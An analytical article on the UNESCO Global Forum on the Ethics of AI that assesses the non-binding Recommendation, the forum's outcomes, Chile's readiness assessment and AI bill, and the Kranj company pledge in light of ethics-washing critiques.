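# Criticisms and influence of the UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI

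## The forum, the Recommendation and what neither can compel

The UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI is an international conference that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, holds with a different host government each time. It has met in Prague (2022), Kranj in Slovenia (2024), Bangkok (2025) and Riyadh (2026). Ministers, officials, regulators, academics, company representatives and civil society groups attend. They discuss one document in particular, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a set of principles and policy advice that its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The forum's main goal is to argue for putting the Recommendation into practice, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's resource guide *Ethical AI and Librarianship*. DevelopmentAid's notice of the Riyadh meeting, *The 4th Global Forum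 on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adds a second purpose, which is to exchange experience of AI policy and regulation between regions.

The Recommendation is soft law, meaning rules that states agree to but that no court or other body can enforce. The forum has even less legal standing because it is a meeting with no power to make rules. The simplest criticism of both is that they bind nobody. This is true of the forum and, with small exceptions, of the Recommendation. Those exceptions matter for judging what a forum could add.

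### Four meetings and what came out of them

The Czech government hosted the first forum on 13 December 2022, in the last weeks of its presidency of the Council of the European Union. In 2023, between forums, UNESCO published its two main instruments for applying the Recommendation: the readiness assessment, a structured review of how prepared a country is, and the Ethical Impact Assessment, a procedure for examining the likely effects of a particular AI system. The Recommendation already provided for both, so UNESCO would probably have produced them without the forum.

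Slovenia hosted the second forum on 5 and 6 February 2024 at a conference centre outside Kranj. (Digital Watch's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025* places it in Ljubljana, the nearby capital.) At the forum, eight companies and industry bodies signed the Kranj pledge, a letter of commitment to the Recommendation, and UNESCO opened an online observatory that publishes material on how individual countries govern AI.

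UNESCO launched a Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities and a Global Network of Civil Society and Academia at the Bangkok forum, held from 24 to 27 June 2025, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics* reports that Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, announced the supervisory network. Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD (2025), sent its head of AI to a closed session of the supervisory network on 24 June, where organisers presented its mission and the advantages of joining, and existing members discussed what it should do first.

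This network brings the forum closer to people with enforcement powers than anything else it has launched. A data protection regulator can investigate and fine companies, but those powers come from national or European law, and joining a UNESCO network adds none. Any effect the network has will be indirect, through regulators who compare cases and then decide differently at home. Accounts written in the weeks of the launch were too early to show such an effect.

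The Bangkok forum also had a research programme, whose proceedings UNESCO published in January 2026. IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* describes 36 abstracts, which UNESCO and IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana that works under UNESCO's auspices, selected after a global call for papers. One track covered technical aspects of governance, and the other covered social science, policy, law and philosophy. A separate "outcome" document, BRIDGES's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*, came from two side events attended by scholars, activists, indigenous leaders and others, though its title page could mislead a hurried reader into thinking that governments issued it.

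Reports differ on how many people attended the Bangkok forum. ASPBAE, a regional association for adult education that took part, gives over 1,200 participants from 88 countries, including more than 35 ministers. Media Rights Agenda gives the same participant and country totals. IRCAI, writing later, gives more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries. *Thailand hosts 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics at Centara Grand* (2025), a report of the opening in the local newspaper Pattaya Mail, gives over 104 countries. IRCAI may have used a later count that included online viewers or more Thai visitors, which would fit its having more than twice as many participants as ASPBAE from almost the same number of countries. This is a guess, and the lower figure is the safer estimate of the meeting's size.

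According to the United Nations' *4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Riyadh forum ran from 14 to 17 September 2026, with the opening ceremony on the 15th. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, organised it with UNESCO and the International Centre for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), a Saudi centre under UNESCO's auspices. Xinhua's Arabic-language dispatch, *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), gives 1,200 participants, more than 100 speakers and more than 30 sessions. Those numbers date from the opening day, so they probably describe registrations and the planned programme, and a final count may differ as widely as Bangkok's did.

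### Did governments agree on anything?

The Riyadh meeting produced the nearest thing to a diplomatic text in the forum's history. On 15 September, a ministerial session ended with what the press called an international joint declaration. According to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), a dispatch from Senegal's national press agency, the declaration calls for closer international cooperation, continued reliance on the Recommendation, and more UNESCO help for states writing national strategies. It focuses particularly on developing countries, especially in Africa, and on the gap in access to AI infrastructure. The passages in the dispatch contain no deadline, sum of money or commitment by a named state.

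The reports don't fully support calling the statement "international". The dispatch and the Saudi newspaper Alyaum's *بيان دولي من الرياض يدعو لتعزيز التعاون في تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) both name Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE as the three issuers. Both accounts go back to the Saudi Press Agency, the host state's own news service. The session was closed, and its three chairs came from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, ICAIRE and UNESCO. About sixty ministers and international representatives took part in the forum, and some of them may have commented on the draft or approved it in the room, but neither report mentions any other government signing it.

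At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. That declaration was not binding either, but anyone can look up who agreed to it. On the public record, no meeting of the forum has produced a text that governments negotiated with each other and endorsed by name. The Riyadh statement is better described as a statement by the hosts that came out of a ministerial meeting.

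### What the Recommendation contains

Governments had negotiated earlier, over the Recommendation itself. In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its members, instructed the Director-General to prepare an instrument on AI ethics "in the form of a recommendation", which ruled out a treaty from the start. A draft went to member states in March 2021, and government experts worked through it in two sessions, in April and June. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) lists about 300 participants from 102 member states, with 49 observers. The familiar figure of 193 is the whole membership at the time of adoption, and a little over half of those states had sent people to the drafting.

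The text has layers that run from the general to the practical. At the top are four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just societies. Ten principles follow. They include proportionality, safety and security, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. Then come eleven policy areas, with advice to governments on each:

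- ethical impact assessment
- governance and stewardship
- data policy
- development and international cooperation
- environment and ecosystems
- gender
- culture
- education and research
- communication and information
- economy and labour
- health and social well-being

A last part covers monitoring and evaluation.

Summaries tend to make the Recommendation sound stricter than it is. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* lists "explicit bans" on social scoring and mass surveillance. Under the text states agreed on, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". "Should" is the strongest verb available in a recommendation of this type. A government that runs such a system acts against the Recommendation but does not thereby breach an international obligation, although human rights treaties may forbid the same conduct.

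### What member states owe

UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021) cites Article IV, paragraph 4, of UNESCO's Constitution as the basis for the drafting. That paragraph distinguishes conventions from recommendations. A convention needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and then binds only the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs a simple majority and is not ratified. Under UNESCO's rules of procedure, a recommendation sets out principles and norms and invites member states to apply them, by legislation or otherwise, as their own constitutions allow. The preamble of the Recommendation on AI specifies that states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development also describes implementation as voluntary in its policy database entry *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*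 (2026).

Two duties do bind, because they come from the Constitution, which is a treaty.

First, every member state must submit a new recommendation to its "competent authorities", the bodies with power to act on it, within a year of the close of the session that adopted it. These are usually a parliament or a ministry. The session that adopted the Recommendation ended on 24 November 2021, so the deadline was 24 November 2022, less than three weeks before the Prague forum. This duty requires only that the state submit the text, and the authorities do not have to act on it.

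Second, Article VIII requires member states to report to UNESCO on what they have done about its recommendations, at times the General Conference sets. Reports are normally due every four years, which put the first round on AI in 2025. The secretariat combines them into a single report for the General Conference. Governments write their own reports, and a state can fully meet this duty by reporting that it has taken no action.

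A state that misses either duty risks only some embarrassment. UNESCO has no court or inspectors to enforce these duties, and its Constitution sets no penalty for failing to report. The Constitution does penalize unpaid dues, by taking away a member's vote in the General Conference when its arrears exceed its total contributions for the current and previous years. The United States lost its vote under this rule in 2013.

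### The objection and the answers to it

The complaint that "nothing here binds anyone" combines three criticisms. The first is that a government can vote for the Recommendation and continue doing what it advises against, while a person harmed by an AI system gains no legal claim from it. The second is that ministers can attend the forum and praise the principles without taking on any new obligation. The third, about voluntary AI ethics in general, is that agreement is weak evidence of what the parties intend when it requires them to give up nothing. A vote by 193 states is therefore much less impressive if none of them gave anything up for it.

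UNESCO's officials have never claimed that the Recommendation can compel states. When it was adopted in 2021, Azoulay said it set a global framework "while giving States the responsibility to apply it at their level", and that UNESCO would help them and ask for regular reports, according to Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议* (2021). That approach leaves enforcement to national law. Speakers in Riyadh took a similar position five years later. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the Saudi Data and AI Authority, argued for common principles with policies that fit each country's priorities and culture. UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, said the forum would look at how to turn principles into practice.

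This answer still leaves each government to decide how far it will restrain itself. It works for a country that wants to regulate AI and lacks a model to follow, but it does very little about one that uses AI to watch its own citizens. The readiness assessments are the place to look for evidence of whether countries that want to regulate AI have changed their laws.

Defenders of soft law argue more convincingly that a non-binding text can lead to a binding one. UNESCO's General Conference adopted a recommendation against the illicit trade in cultural property in 1964, then a convention on the same subject, under almost the same title, in 1970. Most of the world's states have since joined that convention. But recommendations do not always lead to conventions. UNESCO's 1974 recommendations on the status of scientific researchers and on international education led only to new recommendations,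 in 2017 and 2023 respectively. The Recommendation on AI could prepare the way for binding law, but these precedents give no reason to expect it by default. Press summaries of the Riyadh statement mentioned no proposal for a treaty.

### The Council of Europe's treaty as a comparison

The other half of the case for soft law is breadth, and the Council of Europe offers a nearly ideal comparison. It is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It began work on AI rules in the autumn of 2019, within weeks of UNESCO, but chose to write a treaty. UNESCO adopted its text within two years. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members,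 to enter into force, and it was still not in force in September 2025.

Its reach is also narrower. The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China and Russia both belong to UNESCO, but China took no part in the negotiations and Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022.

The convention places legal obligations on its parties, including a duty to provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. To secure these obligations, the negotiators accepted a narrower convention. It does not cover national defence, and a party may exempt activities that protect its national security. For private companies, a party can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other measures. The Recommendation's sentence on mass surveillance has no exception for defence or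 national security, because states will accept a broader rule when nobody can hold them to it.

The convention is binding, but its enforcement differs less from the Recommendation's than that word suggests. No international court enforces it, and its parties will report to a conference of the parties, much as states report to UNESCO. Its advantage is mostly domestic, because ratification obliges a government to bring its law into line and gives national courts and parliaments a commitment to cite. That advantage is substantial, and the Recommendation offers nothing like it. The evidence so far roughly fits the trade-off that defenders of soft law describe, in which UNESCO gets more states to join sooner but gets less from each of them.

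### The United States

The Recommendation was adopted broadly, but without the United States, home to many of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The country had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and so had no vote. The rapporteur's report lists it, with the Holy See, as a non-member state observing the 2021 negotiations. The United States rejoined in July 2023, after the Prague forum and before the other three. It did not have to sign the Recommendation, since states do not sign UNESCO recommendations, but rejoining brought it under the general duty to report.

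On 22 July 2025 the State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again. It cited UNESCO's admission of Palestine and what it called divisive social and cultural causes, but not AI. Under UNESCO's constitution a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so American membership ends on 31 December 2026. After that, the US government will not even have to report to UNESCO, though American officials and companies can still attend the forum as guests. The United States also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened, but it has not ratified the convention and so is not a party to it.

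## Whether the process has shaped national AI strategies and laws

The readiness assessment is the most direct route from the Recommendation to national policy, and UNESCO often cites it as evidence of progress. Chile was the first country to complete the assessment, in October 2023. It has since revised its AI policy and debated an AI law. Chile's official documents can be used to check how much of the revised policy and the proposed law came from UNESCO.

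### How an assessment works

A government starts the process by inviting UNESCO to help. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out how the two divide the work. The country forms a national team and hires local consultants, according to the Latin American AI Index, a regional comparison by Chile's national AI centre. In Chile, according to UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023), the science ministry coordinated the work, a firm called Foresight drafted the report, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave money.

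Officials then answer a questionnaire covering five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Many questions are factual, such as whether the country has a data protection law, who enforces it and how much the country spends on research. Much of the information comes from the government under review, which is a weakness of the method.

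The next stage is consultation, which in Chile brought more than 200 people to round tables in six regions and more than 100 experts to online sessions. They discussed how AI might affect work, democracy, government, public services and the environment, and how to regulate it.

The last step is a country report. Chile's makes 20 recommendations, marks ten as priorities, and gives each recommendation a responsible institution and a suggested timeframe. Despite this detail, the government does not have to accept the recommendations, reply to them or explain later why it ignored one.

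UNESCO said that over 50 countries were taking part in February 2024, the month of the Kranj forum, and over 70 in June 2025, the month of the Bangkok forum. These figures count participating countries and don't show how many changed a law, a difference that UNESCO's wording sometimes blurs. *WSIS Action Line C10* (2024), a UNESCO conference notice from May, described the Recommendation as "now being implemented in over 50 countries" through its tools. Chile had finished the first assessment only seven months earlier, so many of those countries were probably still filling in the questionnaire.

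### Three tests of influence

Three conditions should hold before the process is credited with shaping a country's AI strategy or laws. The strategy or law should cite the Recommendation or the assessment. It should contain something the assessment proposed before the government did, because an assessment that endorses existing plans didn't cause them. And no other source should explain its content better.

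The Recommendation has two obvious rivals. The European Union's AI Act, a binding 2024 law, sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses. The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019, are voluntary like the Recommendation but two years older. Okolo and Raji (2026) describe in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* how European rules spread to poorer countries that had little part in writing them, a pattern known as the Brussels effect.

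The rival sources overlap heavily with the Recommendation. All three favour transparency, safety and accountability, so finding those words in a national strategy is almost no evidence of where they came from. The Recommendation is more distinctive in its chapter on culture and, to a lesser degree, in its chapters on gender and the environment.

### Chile's national policy

Chile published its first national AI policy in 2021 and approved a revision in April 2024. The revision's official text, Ministerio de Ciencia's decree *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), appeared in the government gazette the following January.

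Chile's decree on its revised AI policy clearly cites UNESCO's work. It counts the 300 people consulted for the assessment as participants in the policy's revision, and it takes figures on mobile subscriptions and data centres from the assessment. It also cites the Recommendation's point that rich countries have dominated the debate over AI principles. Chile's foreign ministry told the United Nations that the new policy had incorporated the Recommendation's principles.

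It is harder to find a measure that the assessment proposed first. One of its priorities was to update the national policy, but the report notes that this was already under way. Mediabanco, a Chilean news site, reported that the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, brought back the experts behind the 2021 policy within a month of taking office. That was in the spring of 2023, before the consultations began. The assessment also urged Congress to speed up bills on data protection and cybersecurity that were already well advanced. It recommended adding ethical principles to public procurement, where the state purchasing agency had already issued standard terms for AI projects in December 2022.

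UNESCO still took some credit. At the policy's launch in May 2024, Audrey Azoulay praised Chile for accepting the recommendations to protect personal data, according to Marca Chile (2024), the country's promotional agency. The data protection bill became law that year. UNESCO's support may have helped it through its final stages, but the bill was years older than the assessment. The law's effect is also still uncertain. In October 2026 a Senate committee approved in principle a proposal to delay its start by a year, to December 2027, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026).

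The best evidence of influence is the sections added to the policy in 2024. According to the foreign ministry, they cover the environment and climate crisis, culture and heritage, children, inclusion, and international cooperation. The assessment had found that Chile had no specific policy on AI's environmental effects or on using AI to preserve cultural heritage and indigenous languages. It proposed a working group on culture and a public discussion of the environmental impact of AI infrastructure. An EU or OECD template would probably not have prompted a section on culture.

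Even here the assessment was one source among several. The ministry also ran an online consultation with 640 participants and used reports from an expert committee and a Senate working group, any of which could have led to the same additions. Governments can also reach these subjects without UNESCO. Okolo and Raji discuss the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which also gives unusual weight to the environment and cultural identity, and they trace its environmental concerns to Africa's own experience of mining pollution and oil spills.

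The assessment also proposed a specialised body to monitor AI policy and the use of AI systems, but the decree's section on regulation and institutions does not provide for one. That section also does not mention AI strategies for municipalities, perhaps the most original of the ten priorities.

The policy's basic concepts come largely from sources other than the Recommendation. It adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system. Under its first principle, it lists seven guidelines, from human-centred AI to accountability, which correspond in the same order to the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Its descriptions of human control and technical robustness are nearly translations of text that the European Parliament proposed for the AI Act in June 2023. These descriptions are compatible with the Recommendation but were not based on it.

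A further complication is that the ministry both helped to produce the assessment and was its main audience. Foresight Consulting (2024) describes its job as gathering information for the assessment and generating insights for the policy update. A ministry in that position can get its own plans back as UNESCO's advice. That may help a minister persuade colleagues, which would be a real effect, though it differs from giving the ministry new ideas. On balance, the assessment probably widened the policy's agenda and gave it some extra authority, but contributed little to its definitions or principles.

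### Chile's AI bill

UNESCO also claimed a part in Chile's AI legislation, stating in a press release headline that Chile had introduced its bill "following UNESCO's recommendations" (UNESCO, 2024). However, the documents mostly suggest that the European Union influenced the bill.

A group of deputies had introduced an AI bill in April 2023, before the assessment's consultations. Its text, published by Diario Constitucional (2024), cites the European regulation as its base and describes that regulation as adopted in 2021, when it was only a proposal. The government's own bill entered Congress on 7 May 2024, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on it, Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024). Two months later, Etcheverry gave a presentation on AI regulation to a business audience. Her slides, published by ICARE (2024), a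 Chilean business association, list these foreign models: the EU AI Act, the American executive order, China's rules on recommendation algorithms, and international cooperation. UNESCO appears in the last item, beside the International Telecommunication Union and the OECD.

The Chamber of Deputies merged the two bills and sent the result to the Senate, as CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports. The merged bill sorts AI systems into four risk levels. It bans social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. The Senate says the EU AI Act inspired the bill, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026).

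The assessment had also recommended banning unacceptable uses, requiring impact assessments in critical areas and creating an independent supervisor, so UNESCO could fairly call the bill consistent with its advice. But the EU's draft already contained bans and supervisors, and the bill's four-level structure resembles the EU's. The assessment had itself advised Chile to study how the EU, the United States and China were regulating AI.

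That structure may not survive, because José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, wants to replace the bill it inherited. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill incongruous and objected to its European emphasis on risks and prohibitions, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The government looked to the United States and Singapore instead. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that by October the ministry was preparing a more flexible text without risk categories. Experts warned that the challenge would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected, according to Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026).

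The Senate's science committee waited for the government's text, did not get it, and in November unanimously approved the old bill in principle. The government filed its replacement on 4 December, the deadline for amendments. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a framework law that would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation and would leave penalties to existing laws. More than three years after the assessment began, Chile still has no AI law, and the debate is over whether to follow Europe or the United States and Singapore. The assessment had correctly identified Chile's four-year presidential cycle as one of the obstacles to long-term AI policy.

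### El Salvador, Kenya and Saudi Arabia

In 2026, El Salvador presented its readiness report, which UNESCO had prepared with the country's National Artificial Intelligence Agency. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* credits the country with strong legal structures, including data protection and cybersecurity laws. These laws and the agency predate the report, so it can't have caused either. It is too early to tell whether the report will influence El Salvador's next AI policies.

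A 2023 Kenyan bill would create a professional society for robotics and AI and require licences for these technologies. Okolo and Raji list its five principles: public good, safety and security, privacy, accountability, and diversity and inclusion. The Recommendation contains something close to each, but so do most documents of this kind. Chile completed the first assessment late in 2023, so the bill is very unlikely to have drawn on a finished Kenyan one. The bill's main practical measure, licensing, is not a central proposal of the Recommendation, so the two share little beyond vocabulary.

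At the opening of the Riyadh forum, Abdullah Alghamdi said that the AI ethics principles Saudi Arabia issued in 2022 accorded with the Recommendation, Xinhua reported. This may well be true, but the claim comes from the government that wrote the principles, and it doesn't establish that they would have been different without UNESCO. The readiness methodology came out a year later, so it can't have influenced them. Saudi Arabia also belongs to the G20, which in 2019 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, and those could account for much the same content.

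### The Santiago Declaration

Latin American governments have also worked on AI ethics as a region. In October 2023, Chile, UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, convened a summit of senior officials in Santiago. Governments there signed the Santiago Declaration, which promotes ethical AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to Chile's decree, the purpose was to give the region a common voice in global debates on AI. The foreword to Chile's readiness report also credits the country with a leading role in establishing a regional AI council, with CAF's support.

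The summit, a regional meeting rather than one of the four forums, had a modest but traceable effect on Chile's AI policy. The readiness report, published in the same month as the summit, called it the ideal occasion to present the proposed update of the policy. The decree then lists the summit's results among the inputs to the revised policy. The summit therefore gave officials a date to work towards and material to use, but this doesn't show that the declaration changed the law in any of the countries that signed it.

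### Measuring effects in many countries

Case studies provide limited evidence, and Chile is an unusually favourable case. The Global Index on Responsible AI is a broader source that compares how countries govern AI from a human rights perspective. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026) sets out the method for the second edition. Its 38 indicators cover five dimensions: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, work and training, safety, and the state's own use of AI. For each dimension, researchers look at government policy, the work of civil society groups, and background conditions such as the rule of law. A country loses points if its government uses AI systems that meet the index's definition of unacceptable risk.

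The index suits this question better than UNESCO's counts of participants do. It covers evidence that governments have acted on their policies as well as published them, and its indicators match the Recommendation's principles and policy areas, except for health and international cooperation. But the index doesn't record why a country acted. A high score for a country with a readiness assessment would not show that the assessment caused it, since governments that invite UNESCO in are likely to be more interested in AI regulation already. A better test would compare how scores changed in similar countries with and without assessments, but this would be difficult for now because the index's second edition revised both the framework and the scoring.

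UNESCO could commission such a study itself, though it might not make much use of the results. The Joint Inspection Unit, which oversees organisations across the UN system, reviewed UNESCO's management in 2025. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026) found that UNESCO had improved its evaluation practices but did not yet systematically use evaluation findings in its planning. The review covered UNESCO's administration as a whole and did not assess the AI programme, so it gives reason for caution about how UNESCO learns from its work but does not show that the readiness assessments have failed.

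### What the forum added

A country can complete a readiness assessment without the forum. Chile began and finished its assessment between the Prague and Kranj meetings, and a ministry, a consultancy and a foundation did the work or paid for it. The decree's chronology of the national policy from 2019 to 2024 lists the readiness assessment and the Santiago summit but neither Prague nor Kranj. Publicity did not depend on the forum either, since Azoulay travelled to Santiago for the policy's launch.

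The forum probably contributes most by persuading other governments to sign up for an assessment. Ministers whose countries have finished one can talk there to ministers who are considering it, and UNESCO can announce how many countries have joined. That number rose by about twenty between the Kranj and Bangkok forums, but recruitment at the forum and routine approaches by UNESCO staff would explain the rise equally well. A forum date could also push a government to finish a report, as the Santiago summit seems to have done. Chile's record suggests limits to this, since the ministry had planned to publish its revised policy by the end of 2023 and missed that date by months.

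The Riyadh meeting gave researchers a chance to criticise the assessments. IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026) invited papers for a workshop on the Recommendation's first five years, including critical papers on how countries had used the readiness assessment. This was welcome, but the organisers were UNESCO and two centres that work under its auspices. Individual submissions had to be 500 to 1,000 words, which leaves little room to trace what a ministry and a parliament did with a recommendation.

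## Company pledges, host governments and the charge of ethics-washing

Eight companies signed the Kranj pledge at the forum's 2024 meeting, so it is more closely tied to the forum than the readiness assessments are. The pledge is the forum's clearest attempt to influence companies directly. It is also an obvious target for the charge of ethics-washing, which means using ethical statements to improve a reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Host governments can improve their reputations in much the same way, and Saudi Arabia is the hardest case.

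### What the companies signed

UN News' *World News in Brief* lists the signatories: Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefónica, GSMA and INNIT. GSMA lobbies for the world's mobile network operators, and INNIT is a Silicon Valley "eating technology" company. Most of the eight mainly use, adapt or sell AI that others develop. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were not on the list, and it is unclear whether any of the four has signed since.

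In the two-page letter, the companies accept that everyone who designs, develops, buys, sells or uses AI has a duty to respect human rights. The duty covers businesses, universities, public bodies and civil society groups. The fullest public summary of the letter is *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies*, by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group.

The companies also agree on the need for due diligence, which means looking for the harm a system could do and taking timely steps to prevent or remedy it "in line with domestic legislation". They call this "an ethical minimum which must be upheld". They describe testing before release as essential but insufficient, because updates and further training can change a system already on sale, so they are also "conscious of the need" for risk assessments after release.

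This is sensible, and the point about systems changing after release is good, but being conscious of a need is not the same as promising to meet it. The only specific commitment in the summary is to collaborate with UNESCO on building ethical and responsible AI, which a company could arguably keep by attending meetings.

UNESCO described the letter in much stronger terms. Its press release on the signing, *AI Ethics*, claims that the agreement "compels the companies to fully play their role in guaranteeing human rights". UN News shortened this to "compels companies to fully guarantee human rights", which is a far bigger promise. Yet Media Rights Agenda's long summary, which quotes the letter often, mentions no deadline, reporting duty, audit or sanction. Audrey Azoulay said the companies had made "the same concrete commitment" as the member states, but the Recommendation doesn't bind states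 either.

### The Business Council and the Ethical Impact Assessment

By the time of the Kranj forum, UNESCO also had a standing group for companies, the Business Council for Ethics of AI, co-chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica. Salesforce agreed at the forum to join, and UNESCO announced that the company would share good practice, conduct impact assessments and run awareness campaigns. The Australian telecoms company Telstra joined later, as Total Telecom reported, though joining the council is not the same as signing the letter.

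The council has since gained a national branch. Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America's first national AI ethics business council* describes a body that connects companies, universities and public authorities. Its board took office in March 2026, according to Quanam, a member company whose chief compliance officer became vice president. These announcements of members, plans and appointments are evidence that the council is active, but not that any member has changed a product.

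The council's most important task involves the Ethical Impact Assessment. UNESCO intends this tool to check whether a particular algorithm is in line with the Recommendation and to give the public information about AI systems and their development. Users first describe the system, its purpose and who is responsible for it, then answer questions about the Recommendation's principles. UNESCO said in its press release on the Kranj pledge that the council was committed to "designing and implementing" the tool, but it had already published the tool by then, so the companies were probably revising it or adapting it for business.

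This creates a conflict of interest. A company that sells AI benefits from an assessment that is cheap, private and easy to pass, and both Microsoft and Salesforce sell systems that a government might want to assess. UNESCO also gives the council a part in developing "intelligent regional regulations", so the same companies could influence both the assessment and the law behind it.

There are still good reasons to involve companies, because developers know how their systems work and what records they keep, and an assessment they couldn't complete would be useless. The conflict would be manageable if companies only advised, people without a commercial interest settled the questions, and UNESCO published the changes each company had asked for. UNESCO's descriptions of the council don't specify who has the final say. The stakes are fairly low while the tool is voluntary, but would rise quickly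 if governments wrote it into their purchasing rules.

### What critics mean by ethics-washing

Ben Wagner, who studies technology and human rights, made an early version of the argument in his 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. He thought companies and governments were turning to ethics because it was a softer option than law. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, came to a similar view as a member of the expert group that wrote the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines. He complained that the group had given up the "red lines" he had worked on, on uses such as autonomous weapons and social scoring, and that industry was using ethical debate to delay regulation.

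Luciano Floridi, another philosopher, used the term "ethics bluewashing" in 2019 for making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. An older meaning of "bluewashing" fits Kranj even better. Critics of the UN Global Compact, a scheme for company pledges that began in 2000, applied the word to firms that used their association with the United Nations, whose flag is blue, to improve their image.

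The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 against the opposite mistake of "ethics bashing", her term for dismissing all ethical work as corporate cover because some of it is.

All four were writing about voluntary AI ethics in general, years before the Kranj pledge. The charge against the pledge applies their argument to a specific case, so it needs checking against the pledge's details. Wagner's essay offers a way to do this, with six conditions that a serious ethical commitment should meet.

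The Kranj pledge does well on two of Wagner's criteria. He wanted a stable list of standards not chosen for convenience, and the companies took theirs from a text that 193 states had adopted. He also wanted ethics to support human rights rather than replace them, and the pledge puts human rights near its centre.

The letter does worse on Wagner's conditions about process. He asked for independent external oversight and for openness about how a company reaches its decisions, but the summary of the letter mentions neither. He also asked for regular involvement of the people affected. The letter offers general support for working with many stakeholders but apparently no procedure for doing so. Finally, he asked for a clear account of what happens when an ethical commitment conflicts with the law. The phrase "in line with domestic legislation" suggests that the law takes precedence, which is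 a problem when a company's customer is a government with a lawful programme of mass surveillance.

The pledge has better content than a typical company code but almost no means of enforcement. Whether it amounts to ethics-washing depends on the companies' motives and conduct. They clearly gained some good publicity. There is little evidence that they signed to avoid regulation, although the council's role in regional rules deserves watching. The main question is whether they changed what they did. Answering it requires knowing how each company tested its systems before and after February 2024, and a short public report from each signatory would help considerably.

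### How companies behave after making promises

The best evidence on a comparable pledge comes from the United States, where sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on topics such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

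The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. The worst results were on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on this commitment and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but 17% fits its company-by-company results.)

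Two of the sixteen, Microsoft and Salesforce, had also signed at Kranj. Microsoft scored 73%. Salesforce scored 50%, including zero for model weights. The scores cover a different set of promises, so they can't show whether either company kept the Kranj pledge. They suggest, though, that signatories of the same document can differ widely in what they disclose.

The scores measure what companies published, so a company that did the work without disclosing it gets no credit. The method can also be generous, because companies that make no audio or image models mostly got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images. More importantly, a high score doesn't mean that the commitment caused the conduct. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but they may well have been doing more before they signed anything.

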